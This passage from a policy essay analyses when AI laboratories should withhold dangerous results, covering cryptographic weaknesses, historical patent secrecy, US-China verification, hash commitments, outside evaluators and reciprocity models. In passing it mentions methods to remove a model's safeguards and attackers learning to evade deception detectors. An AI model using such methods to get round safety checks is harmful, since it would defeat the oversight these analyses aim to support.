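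The companies also brought forward their deadline for moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography. They had planned to finish several years from now, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. That leaves almost seven months from the date of the statement. At the rates used above, the secret has a 68% chance of lasting that long if there is one outside rival and a 14% chance if there are five.

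This case suits withholding unusually well in one respect, because the replacement already exists and defenders can install it without knowing what is wrong with the old system. Switching to different mathematics need not reveal where the flaw was, as an ordinary patch does.

Rivals may soon rediscover such results, since two companies found weaknesses independently within what they describe as recent months. The companies argued for migrating quickly partly because American laboratories are not the only ones, but this did not lead them to publish. Their deadline also applies only to their own systems. If banks, hospitals and other organisations need three years to migrate, the chance of staying ahead of even one rival is about 13%. Migration may also come too late to protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded and can decrypt once the method is available.

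Some critics objected to restrictions on the research itself. *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) relays reports that Google had largely halted its cryptography research in November, that Anthropic's had been on hold since October, and that OpenAI had stopped some work at the NSA's request. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and whether to have laboratories submit significant findings to it first. The cryptographer Matt Blaze (2026) wrote that "We can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers", because cryptography improves through inconvenient discoveries. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) likewise argued that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger. The companies cited Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making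 similar discoveries.

These are good objections to a pause in research, but a laboratory can accept them and still withhold its methods. Defenders start preparing only after someone willing to warn them finds the weakness. If American laboratories stop looking, foreign ones can continue, and defenders may lose the warning that makes a delay useful. The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft, since nobody can steal a result that doesn't exist. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an Axios report that intelligence officials feared China might steal the laboratories' work.

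The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, also opposed a halt to the research, but he complained mainly about the silence. The government would not say which encryption was weak, the experts who could have explained were keeping quiet, and people were panicking. He called this an expensive way to carry out major upgrades. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, viewed silence more favourably, arguing that responsible communication sometimes means waiting.

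In the rediscovery model, this disagreement depends on the size of two effects. Naming the weak systems would help defenders decide what to replace first, which shortens the time they need (D), but it would also show rivals where to look, which raises the rate of rediscovery (r). If naming them halved D, defenders would be less likely to finish in time if r tripled, but more likely if r rose by only half. Outsiders can't estimate either effect without knowing what the companies found, so they have to rely on the judgement of the companies and the government.

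### When delay is worthless

Delay achieves little if nobody is preparing a defence. In August 2026 OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter, warned that there was limited time to strengthen defences before AI-enabled attacks became much more common. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) pointed out that the signatories had made no commitments, set no deadlines and promised no specific investments. Some were already helping defenders, such as Anthropic through Project Glasswing, but the letter gave no reason to expect a fix by any particular date. The cryptography statement was more useful because it included a deadline that outsiders can check.

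Even without a defence, a delay can save some money when the harm is continuous. If a fraud technique costs its victims $10 million a month, keeping it secret for another 3.5 months saves them $35 million. A delay does much less against an attack that needs to succeed only once, such as the release of an engineered virus, because the attack would just happen later.

Delay can also achieve little when the most dangerous attackers are well funded. Because of the access effect, rich groups can afford to reproduce an expensive result before poor ones can, and a foreign intelligence agency may also be able to steal it. Suppose an agency has a 50% chance of getting the result each year and criminals have a 5% chance. After two years, there is a 75% chance that the agency has it and about a 10% chance that the criminals do. Withholding has then protected a hospital worried about extortion by criminal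 gangs much better than a defence ministry worried about espionage.

The ministry may not notice when the delay ends. An agency that finds a way into foreign networks has good reason to keep it secret, so the lack of a publication doesn't show that rivals have yet to find the method. Defenders who face such an agency should plan as though it may already know the method, and repair the systems it would most want to enter before those that only criminals would attack.

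## What secrecy costs the country that practises it

Withholding a result delays everyone who would have used it, including researchers at home. Critics of secrecy argue that it delays domestic researchers more than foreign rivals. A well-funded Chinese laboratory that can't read an American paper can repeat the experiments, train its own model on an American model's answers, or hire someone who has worked in the United States. A doctoral student in Ohio, a small start-up or an independent safety researcher can do few of these things, and the paper is often their only source. If the critics are right, a country that withholds research to protect its lead may reduce that lead.

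### "Security by accomplishment"

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was building weapons with American science. Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, compared the Soviet intelligence network to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner" that collected formulas, patents and blueprints. Researchers withdrew papers from international meetings at short notice because the government insisted on it.

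The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) examined whether such controls were worthwhile. People usually call it the Corson report, after the panel's chair, the physicist Dale Corson. The Department of Defense helped pay for the study. The panel's 19 members included a former director of the National Security Agency, and intelligence officials gave them secret briefings. Artificial intelligence was one of the example fields in the panel's instructions.

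The panel agreed that the Soviet Union had acquired a lot of American technology, but concluded that very little of it came from universities and open scientific communication. Nobody showed the panel a documented case in which open communication had directly caused a loss critical to national security, though the panel cautioned that this didn't prove a lack of Soviet interest in American research. The armed forces also faced a dilemma, because controls meant to slow the Soviet Union could slow American military development too. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2012), the panel thought that "security by accomplishment" might have more to offer than security through secrecy. This meant staying ahead by making new discoveries faster than a rival could exploit the old ones.

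President Reagan adopted much of this reasoning in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the 1985 *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive says that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the government has to classify it, preferably before awarding the grant. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that the directive still left the administration a loophole. Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021), a guide for the university's researchers, still used the directive's definition of fundamental research in 2025.

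NSDD-189 does little for a researcher who wants to know how the best AI models work. It defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and sets it apart from proprietary research. A university can therefore publish its own findings, but it has no right to see those of OpenAI or Anthropic. Because the definition depends on what is ordinarily published, if AI companies stop publishing a kind of research, that research looks less like the kind the directive was written to protect.

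The Corson report's evidence may not carry over to AI either. The case for openness in 1982 rested partly on the panel's serious doubts about how much the Soviet Union could gain from the science it received. Chinese AI laboratories, by contrast, have shown that they can turn a published idea into a competitive model within months.

### What wartime secrecy did to American inventors

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered applicants to keep more than 11,000 inventions secret, or about one in 25 of those it received. They included work on radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. An applicant who disclosed such an invention could go to prison for two years. The office lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

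Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden end to measure the effects of secrecy. He compared inventions that had been secret for different lengths of time. An application from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years, and one from 1945 for a few months. Comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would have been misleading, because officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy. He measured each invention against other patents of the same class and year, and excluded the atomic bomb project, whose patents mostly remained secret after the war.

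Long secrecy reduced later work on an invention. Among owners without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely than those from 1940 to be cited by at least one later patent, after allowing for differences between years. Gross also estimates that the 1945 patents received about 1.65 times as many citations. He found no clear effect at high citation counts, so secrecy may have had little effect on the most influential inventions. The gap in citations was largest among citing patents filed three or four years after the secret one, then faded. Secrecy seems to have deprived the field of a few years of follow-on inventions without causing later inventors to forget the originals.

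Firms were also less likely to keep patenting in fields where they had received secrecy orders. Gross's estimates imply that a firm whose wartime applications in a field had all become secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in the five years after the war than a firm with almost no secret applications. For firms with fewer than 20 patents before 1940, the difference was 67 points. Gross cannot be certain whether these firms stopped inventing or only stopped patenting. Since the effect was strongest among small firms, he suspects that they did less research.

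Commercial use suffered for a shorter time. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents were in the catalogues, but almost none from secret patents were there in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

There is good evidence that the policy hid the inventions from readers in general. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became more common in books and in other patents only after the government lifted the orders. But Gross did not measure whether secrecy slowed Germany or Japan, and he doesn't know how much harm it did at home in total. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, so American invention as a whole may have lost little.

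### What earlier publication did for later inventors

A change in American patent law provides evidence about reducing secrecy. Until 2000, the US patent office kept applications secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years. The American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999 required the office to publish most new applications 18 months after filing. Congress argued that secrecy was hurting Americans, who could not see what foreign competitors were patenting in the United States and wasted money duplicating their work. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose early publication because they thought it would harm inventors.

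Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, tested these predictions on 316,563 American applications, each with a "twin" application for the same invention at the European Patent Office. Since the 1970s, Europe had published applications after 18 months, so the law changed the treatment of only the American twin. If the American twin began to attract more citations than the European one, the law was the likely cause.

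After the change, American patents received 14.7% more citations within ten years, and the first few citations arrived 25% to 29% sooner. Patents that had been very similar to one another became less so, which suggests that firms duplicated less work. Firms that the law affected more also spent more on research, and an additional 16 months or so of earlier publication went with a 4% increase. The law brought publication forward by an average of about two years according to the working paper, or a year and a half according to Hegde and colleagues' 2023 journal version. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* found that biomedical companies also licensed inventions about ten months sooner.

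These studies measure how much knowledge spreads, but a country deciding whether to withhold research also needs to know who receives it. *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion* studied the same law and found that citations increased but stayed as geographically concentrated as before. Earlier disclosure mainly helped inventors who were already following a subject and could use what they read. If nearby and distant inventors gained in similar proportions, publication sped up the whole field without favouring foreigners.

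Evidence from patents probably understates what an AI company would lose by disclosing its work. An inventor who publishes a patent keeps the exclusive right to the invention, whereas a company that publishes a training method gives it away. The time scale also differs, since Gross studied delays of several years and a year is already a long time in AI.

### American companies and Chinese models

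The most visible drawback of American secrecy in AI is that American companies have started to build on Chinese models. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published an investigation of this shift and concluded that no American open-weight model offers the price and performance that companies want (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, similarly warned that America's strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

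IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes what three companies told the investigators:

- Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. They help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls.
- DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs.
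- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its programming tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only when an independent developer recognised the original.

It is less clear that these companies depend on China. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model would take six months, but said it could stop using most of the others almost immediately. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. A company can keep running a model it has downloaded even if the developer later changes its terms, so China could withhold future versions but not the current one. The House report says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

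Free Chinese models also benefit the American companies that use them. American secrecy means these companies miss the additional benefits of equally good free American models, such as knowing who trained them and how. Restraint over dangerous research explains little of this loss. Airbnb, for example, needs a model that can summarise a complaint about a broken boiler, and no laboratory withholds such a model because criminals might misuse it. American companies keep their best models closed mainly to make money from them. The House report adds that Chinese developers are losing a lot of money by charging low prices and have state support, so an American competitor might struggle even if it released its weights.

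The two chairmen therefore recommended an American initiative to develop open-weight models rather than more secrecy at home. It is one of their 12 recommendations, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*. They also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work. In the press release for the report, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the House Select Committee on China says American companies should not have to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap Chinese ones.

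### What universities and safety researchers cannot see

Researchers outside the leading companies can pay to ask a closed model questions, but they can't examine its weights or training data. They need the weights to find out which parts of the model produce a dangerous answer, and the data, or at least a good description of it, to find out whether the data caused that answer. A company can also change or withdraw a model in the middle of a study, after which nobody outside the company can repeat the experiments.

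American academics therefore do much of this work on open models, including Qwen. They may learn a lot about Qwen that is not true of the strongest American models. In hacking, the House report says that by September 2026 the newest open model from Z.ai could build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. An American university that wants to study how a model does this can download the Chinese model but not Mythos Preview, because Anthropic has not released the weights.

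Critics also claim that companies hide safety findings to protect their reputations. Google DeepMind's reported limits on papers about weaknesses in Google's products could keep such findings from the public, and so could the control that Anthropic and OpenAI sought over outside evaluators. But the reports do not show how many findings have gone unpublished, and a company may withhold findings to protect trade secrets rather than its reputation.

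Even a small number of missing results could mislead people, because companies have more reason to hide failures than successes. Suppose ten laboratories test a method for detecting deception in a model. The method works in four laboratories and fails in six, but only the four successful ones publish. A reader would think the method always works when it usually fails. A start-up might rely on it, and a university might spend a year discovering that it doesn't work. Withholding these failures would protect no one from misuse, unless attackers could learn from them how to evade a detector that companies already use.

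### Rapid progress despite secrecy

Secrecy has clearly not halted progress at the leading American laboratories, which have improved their models quickly while disclosing less about them. Their lead over China has also stayed at roughly six to eight months. But they spent far more on computing over the same years, so they might have advanced even faster with more openness. Their success is also weak evidence about universities and start-ups, the groups that critics of secrecy expect to suffer.

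Another reply is that knowledge can spread among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without publication, because researchers move between them. Gross's study supports the idea that such channels matter. He found no loss of follow-on invention among firms with government research contracts, which could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. But AI researchers who leave Google usually go to another company that can pay a similar salary, so universities and small start-ups learn less of what they know.

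Withholding a few dangerous results is very different from keeping a whole field secret. The United States still issues secrecy orders on patent applications, but between 2005 and 2015 it issued only 1,171 for 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000. If AI laboratories withheld research at that rate, most scientists would not notice.

Restrictions are hard to keep that narrow during an emergency. Officials made only about 4% of wartime applications secret overall, but in radar the share reached 61% in one year. The inventions they chose were later cited more than one and a half times as often as a typical patent, so a country can withhold a larger share of its useful research than the number of results suggests. The reported pauses in cryptography research in 2026 show how caution about a few findings can stop other work on the same subject. A rule about specific results does less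 harm than a rule about topics, although someone still has to decide which results it covers.

### Comparing the delay at home with the delay abroad

A country that withholds research to stay ahead has to compare the progress its own researchers lose with the progress its rival loses. Suppose an American laboratory discovers a training method that makes AI research 10% faster and decides not to publish it. The next table gives assumed figures for each group's share of the country's AI research and the time each group would take to get the method some other way.

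| Group | Share of American research | Delay | Share × delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory that found the method | 30% | None | 0 months |
| Other leading laboratories | 40% | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| Universities and start-ups | 30% | 12 months | 3.6 months |

American research as a whole goes without the method for an average of 6 months and loses 10% of that time, or 0.6 months of progress. If a Chinese rival would take 8 months to find the method independently, it loses 0.8 months of progress, and the American lead grows by 0.2 months, or about six days. If the rival would take only 4 months, it loses 0.4 months, and the American lead shrinks by about six days.

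If the method helps both sides equally, the size of the speedup, here 10%, doesn't affect which side gains. Withholding the method widens the lead only if the rival waits longer for it than the average researcher at home. A method that saves computing power might help a rival with few chips more than it helps Americans. If it made Chinese research 15% faster rather than 10%, withholding it would widen the American lead whenever the Chinese delay was longer than 4 months.

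The average delay at home also depends on who does the research. If the other leading laboratories did 65% of it and universities and start-ups only 5%, the delay would fall from 6 months to 4.5. People who think a few companies now make nearly all the progress will therefore see less harm in secrecy than people who expect the next important idea to come from a university. The calculation treats a month lost by a safety researcher as no worse than a month lost by anyone else, which seems wrong if that researcher would have found a serious danger.

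A laboratory may withhold an attack, such as a way to remove a model's safeguards, to keep it from criminals. Few people at home lose anything from this secrecy, because such a method does not speed up most research. The main drawback is that outsiders can't help to build a defence. Restraint is worthwhile if it prevents more harm in the meantime than the slower defence causes, even if it does nothing for the national lead.

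Nobody has measured either of the table's delays for AI. The evidence is better for the rival's delay than for the other, but it consists of a few cases, such as DeepSeek's R1 and the roughly five months Z.ai took to match Mythos Preview at hacking.

The losses at home are harder to estimate. No study shows how long American universities and start-ups take to learn methods that the leading companies keep secret, or how much sooner other leading companies learn them from new staff. The share of American progress that still comes from published research is also unknown, as is the number of safety findings companies have kept to themselves. Gross could study wartime secrecy because the government lifted thousands of orders on one day. AI companies gradually stopped disclosing their methods while also buying more chips and hiring more people, so the effect of secrecy is hard to separate from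 everything else. The embargo study suggested earlier for Chinese laboratories could help if it also recorded when American universities and start-ups found or began to use each result.

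## What rivals can and cannot observe

A country that withholds research would like its rivals to notice and do the same, but they usually can't tell that it is withholding anything. Anyone can see a paper or a set of model weights the day a laboratory releases it, but if the laboratory keeps a result private, outsiders can't tell whether it had found one.

Breaches of a pact to withhold research are unusually easy to detect, because breaking the pact means publishing. It can still be hard to know whom to blame. If someone posts a dangerous method anonymously, or a company publishes one against its government's wishes, the other side knows that the method is public but not whether the government broke its promise.

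Laboratories that keep a pact not to publish get no credit for it, since they can't prove that they gave anything up. They also can't tell whether a silent rival is cooperating, has found nothing, or is secretly using what it found to train better models or break into foreign networks.

### How little silence reveals

Suppose laboratories A and B have promised to withhold the network-attack method. A has found it and wants to know whether B is cooperating. Six months pass and B publishes nothing. To update its beliefs with Bayes' rule, A multiplies the starting probability of each possibility by the chance that it would have led to six months of silence, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The starting probabilities here are invented.

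| Possibility | Before | After six months of silence |
|---|---|---|
| B has not found the method | 50% | 56% |
| B has it and is keeping its promise | 20% | 22% |
| B has it and is using it in secret | 20% | 22% |
| B has it and would have published by now | 10% | 0% |

Silence has ruled out only the last possibility. A still considers secret use and cooperation equally likely, and ten more years of silence would not change that, because both look the same from outside.

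B's silence is stronger evidence that it would withhold a method when A has reason to think B has the method. Suppose A is 50% sure that B would withhold the method if it found it, and thinks B would otherwise publish it immediately. If B had a 10% chance of finding the method, its silence raises A's confidence to 53%. If B had a 90% chance, it raises A's confidence to 91%. In 2019 OpenAI could treat other groups' silence about GPT-2 as some evidence of restraint because it had spoken with them and knew they had copies.

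A long record helps too. If B had a 30% chance of finding each of five dangerous results and published none of them, A's confidence rises to 86%. But a rival that secretly used all five would have the same record.

Secret use of a method may eventually show in a rival's products. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, including having outsiders test models for unexplained improvements. The testers would need access to the models. A surprising score could justify only a closer look, because nobody can accurately predict how much a given method should improve a model.

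Watching a country's data centres would reveal even less about whether it has a particular method. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Inspectors cannot reliably find every cluster that small. This matters for agreements on development as well as publication. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities until they release a product.

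### When silence gives a secret away

Rivals can infer that research has become secret when publication on a whole subject suddenly stops. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. Two years later, as a lieutenant in the Red Army, he searched recent foreign journals for articles on fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on the subject for two years. He wrote to Stalin that both the Germans and the Western Allies must be working on a bomb and that the Soviet Union should start its own programme.

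The inference was strong because fission had been an active subject. If papers had appeared independently at an average rate of one a month, the chance of two years without any would be e^(−24), or about 4 in 100 billion. Something had clearly changed, but not necessarily because of a bomb programme. The war had also moved many physicists to other work, such as radar, which would have reduced the number of papers even without censorship. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts that the army recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western work that the missing papers had led him to suspect.

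The American committee that Smyth describes controlled publication across the whole field of fission, which left a gap that anyone who read the journals could see. Flyorov would probably not have noticed if only one paper had been missing.

AI companies have some protection against this kind of inference because they now publish so little about training that one more missing paper would not stand out. Cryptographers, by contrast, still publish regularly. If American papers on attacks against one kind of cipher suddenly stopped, foreign codebreakers would know where to look. A laboratory could reduce this risk by withholding the dangerous result while continuing to publish harmless work on the same cipher.

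### Warnings that look like manipulation

A laboratory can try to get credit for restraint by announcing that it is withholding a result. But rivals who believe such an announcement, like Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview, also learn that the result can be found, which helps them. Other rivals may not believe it, and so give the laboratory no credit, because a laboratory that has found nothing could make the same claim.

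Rivals may also suspect that a warning is an attempt to slow them down. In 2026, *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* examined this problem for two competing laboratories. Each has a private system for detecting danger, and each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. A laboratory gains ground if it frightens its rival into caution, so the rival has reason to think the evidence exaggerates the risk.

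This suspicion can make a warning much less persuasive, as an example with illustrative numbers (not the paper's) shows. Suppose laboratory B thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real. An honest laboratory A would warn B 90% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. If B is certain that A is honest, a warning raises B's estimate from 20% to 69%. If B thinks there is a 50% chance that A would issue the warning whether or not the danger is real, B's estimate rises only to 30%.

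The paper finds that selective disclosure can make the problem worse. A laboratory that wants its warning to sound severe may show its rival only the most alarming evidence, which can undermine the rival's trust in everything it shares. The paper also describes a "hysteresis trap", in which laboratories set too high a risk threshold for acting because they fear losing their place in the race, so even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action.

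According to the paper, a warning is most credible to a rival that is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. If a laboratory warns others about a result without publishing it, the rival most likely to believe the warning is therefore also the one most likely to find the result soon, and the warning may speed it up. A rival that is far behind would gain less from the hint but has little reason to believe the warning.

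Rivals may keep racing even if they believe the danger is real. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a limited disaster would not slow a winner-takes-all race unless it also changed the competitors' payoffs, for example by leading governments to hold them liable for damage. Otherwise, a competitor that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has even more reason to try to win.

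### How Chinese commentators read American restraint

The suspicion in the early-warning model closely resembles a Chinese reaction to American calls for caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The heads of OpenAI and xAI quickly expressed support. Less than a week later, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published an investigation, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), which concluded that the companies' real motive was to maintain their dominance of the market.

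Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the leading firms wanted to turn a temporary lead into lasting barriers for other firms. Liu Dian of Fudan University said that compulsory tests and audits would slow competitors more than the leading firms, which could afford them. The newspaper pointed out that the essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plans to raise $100 billion on the stock market, and that the company was still signing huge contracts for computing power. It argued that Anthropic would act differently if it believed its own warning.

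Amodei's essay gave these critics more to criticize by combining the call for caution with support for chip export controls and stronger measures against distillation. Liang Huaixin of the University of International Business and Economics saw this as a desire to preserve the American advantage. Asked about Amodei's views, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would obstruct sound global governance of AI.

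Global Times has a reason to reject the warning, since the same article promotes China's open models as an alternative to American ones. A company can also profit from a warning that is true. But the former White House AI official David Sacks shares the newspaper's suspicion. He called the proposal regulatory capture, meaning that companies were seeking rules to protect themselves. The newspaper's test is also reasonable, because a warning is more convincing when the company issuing it gives up something it would have kept if it thought the danger was imaginary.

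An American request to withhold open weights would probably look even more self-serving. The leading American companies already keep their best models closed, so equal restraint would require little change from them and a great deal from the leading Chinese companies.

### Proving a date with a hash

A laboratory can prove that it had a result on a certain date without revealing the result at the time. It does this with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to the file, or to find two files that produce the same string.

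The laboratory proceeds in three steps:

1. It writes up the result and adds a long random number to the file.
2. It calculates the file's hash and publishes only the hash, for example in a newspaper, so that everyone can see the date.
3. When the result is no longer dangerous, it releases the file, including the random number. Anyone can then calculate the hash and check that it matches.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if the secret were one of a thousand possible settings and a rival could guess the rest of the file, the rival could hash all thousand versions and see which one matched.

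If a laboratory publishes a document's hash and later releases the file, a match proves that the laboratory had exactly this document when it published the hash. This preserves credit, as Breit's dated manuscripts did in 1940, but needs no cooperation from journals. A match doesn't prove that the laboratory refrained from using or selling the result. Until the laboratory releases the file, nobody can tell from the hash whether the file contains a major discovery or something trivial, so rivals get no reassurance during the months when they have to decide whether to publish.

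A laboratory could also cheat by publishing hashes of a hundred guesses and later revealing only the correct one. It can rule this out by publishing one hash a month and promising to release every file eventually. The fixed schedule also keeps rivals from noticing a sudden burst of discoveries. AI models found undisclosed weaknesses in some common cryptography in 2026, so a cautious laboratory might use two unrelated hash functions, both of which a forger would have to break.

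Hashes can cover a laboratory's everyday work as well. Scher suggests a signed record of the lab's code that auditors could check later. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers describes a device that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre and store the hashes elsewhere. Auditors would not see the data, but they could ask the owner to resend an input and check that the hashes match. This would make it harder to use a withheld method secretly in that data centre, but not in one the auditors don't know about.

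### Letting someone else look

A trusted third party can read a withheld result and immediately confirm that it is real and dangerous, which a hash can't do. The designers of HAWK, for example, could have vouched for Anthropic's attack on their scheme before it was public. But sharing the result creates another copy that someone could leak or steal. The third party also can't tell whether the laboratory is using the result or hiding others unless it can inspect the laboratory.

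Embedded evaluators have that kind of access. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to get this access. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. The evaluators can examine this material and report their conclusions.

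Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks and kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) emphasised that the company could not veto METR's conclusions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR stated its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. When a British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to supply the missing material and accepted that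 this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

The episode is good evidence that Anthropic has valuable information it doesn't publish, because an independent organisation has seen it. But Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other AI developers, so the episode isn't evidence of restraint to prevent misuse. Evaluators could provide better evidence if a laboratory let them say why it was withholding a result and whether it was using the result itself.

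Evaluators also depend on the companies they examine. In METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies could make a "silent exit", withdrawing without public notice. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced its decision to allow this and had made it less likely to contest redactions. If a company is missing from such a report, readers can't tell whether it withdrew or never took part.

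### What could work between the United States and China

The remedies differ in how much trust they need and how much they would reveal to a foreign rival.

| Remedy | What it would expose | Prospects between the two countries |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | How often a laboratory makes commitments | Possible now, because anyone can check the match |
| Trusted third party | The whole result, to the third party | Possible only with an institution that both governments trust |
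| Embedded evaluators | Much of a laboratory's internal work | Poor if the evaluators are foreign |
| Government incident channel | Whatever a government chooses to mention | Good for warnings, but it proves nothing |

Beijing has little reason to trust an American nonprofit's word about an American company, and Washington would be just as sceptical of a Chinese evaluator. Exchanging evaluators would solve that problem but create a worse one, because the access that proves compliance also exposes secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this trade-off is why arms control is rare. An inspector checking how a country uses its AI chips could learn how quickly it can mobilise them, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

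Daley proposes "filterability" as a requirement. Inspectors should receive only the fact they need, and the inspected side should be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. It is still unknown whether this can work against a hostile state. Better analysis may not help, because the AI tools that detect cheating can also extract more secrets from the same data. Daley fears a cycle in which each side restricts access to protect its secrets, becomes less certain that the other is complying, and so demands more access to the other.

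The history of nuclear testing suggests that rivals could agree more easily on a ban on publishing certain results than on a ban on secretly using them. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. A publication ban would be more like the treaty's ban on other tests, because each side could detect violations without entering the other's territory. Scher notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already reads scientific literature for signs of secret nuclear work, and rival governments could similarly monitor preprint servers and model-sharing sites. A ban on secret use would be more like a ban on underground tests, since violations would be harder to detect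 from outside.

An incident channel could help when a violation is ambiguous. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Washington could use the hotline to explain an accidental disclosure before Beijing took it for a deliberate breach. In 1939 a muddled press report helped persuade Joliot's team that it was too late for secrecy, and no trusted channel existed to correct it. But if an American official asked whether Chinese laboratories had found a particular weakness, the Chinese side would learn from the question that the weakness exists.

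The two governments could also use the channel to exchange hashes every month, whether or not their laboratories had found anything, and open the files once both judged a result safe to release. If the files showed that a Chinese laboratory had kept the same dangerous method secret for a year, Washington would have a confirmed case of Chinese silence, which would be much better evidence than years of seeing nothing. It would still not know whether the laboratory had used the method in the meantime.

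## Reciprocity and partial coalitions

A laboratory that can see whether a rival publishes dangerous results can practice conditional restraint, withholding its own only as long as the rival does. If some rivals will never agree to this, it can form a partial coalition with those that will.

### When conditional restraint holds

In a prisoner's dilemma that two laboratories play once, both publish. AI laboratories meet the same rivals many times, however, so what one does today can affect how the other treats it later. Suppose that each round brings a new dangerous result that both laboratories hold. Three payoffs matter, with values from the earlier example:

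- T, the temptation, is what a laboratory gets by publishing while its rival withholds (0.5).
- R, the reward, is what each gets if both withhold (0).
- P, the punishment, is what each gets if both publish (−0.5).

Each laboratory also has a discount factor d, between 0 and 1. A payoff in the next round counts d times as much as the same payoff now, and a payoff two rounds away counts d² times as much. A low d can mean that the laboratory is impatient or that it doubts there will be a next round.

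Both laboratories promise to withhold until one of them publishes, and to publish everything from then on. If it takes L rounds to notice a breach, a laboratory that cheats gets T for L rounds and P for ever after. One that keeps its promise gets R in every round. The totals are

R / (1 − d) for keeping the promise, and

(T × (1 − d^L) + P × d^L) / (1 − d) for breaking it.

The first is at least as large as the second when

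d^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these payoffs the right side is 0.5 / 1, or 0.5. The slower the rival is to notice, the more each laboratory has to care about the future:

| Rounds before the rival notices (L) | Smallest d that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

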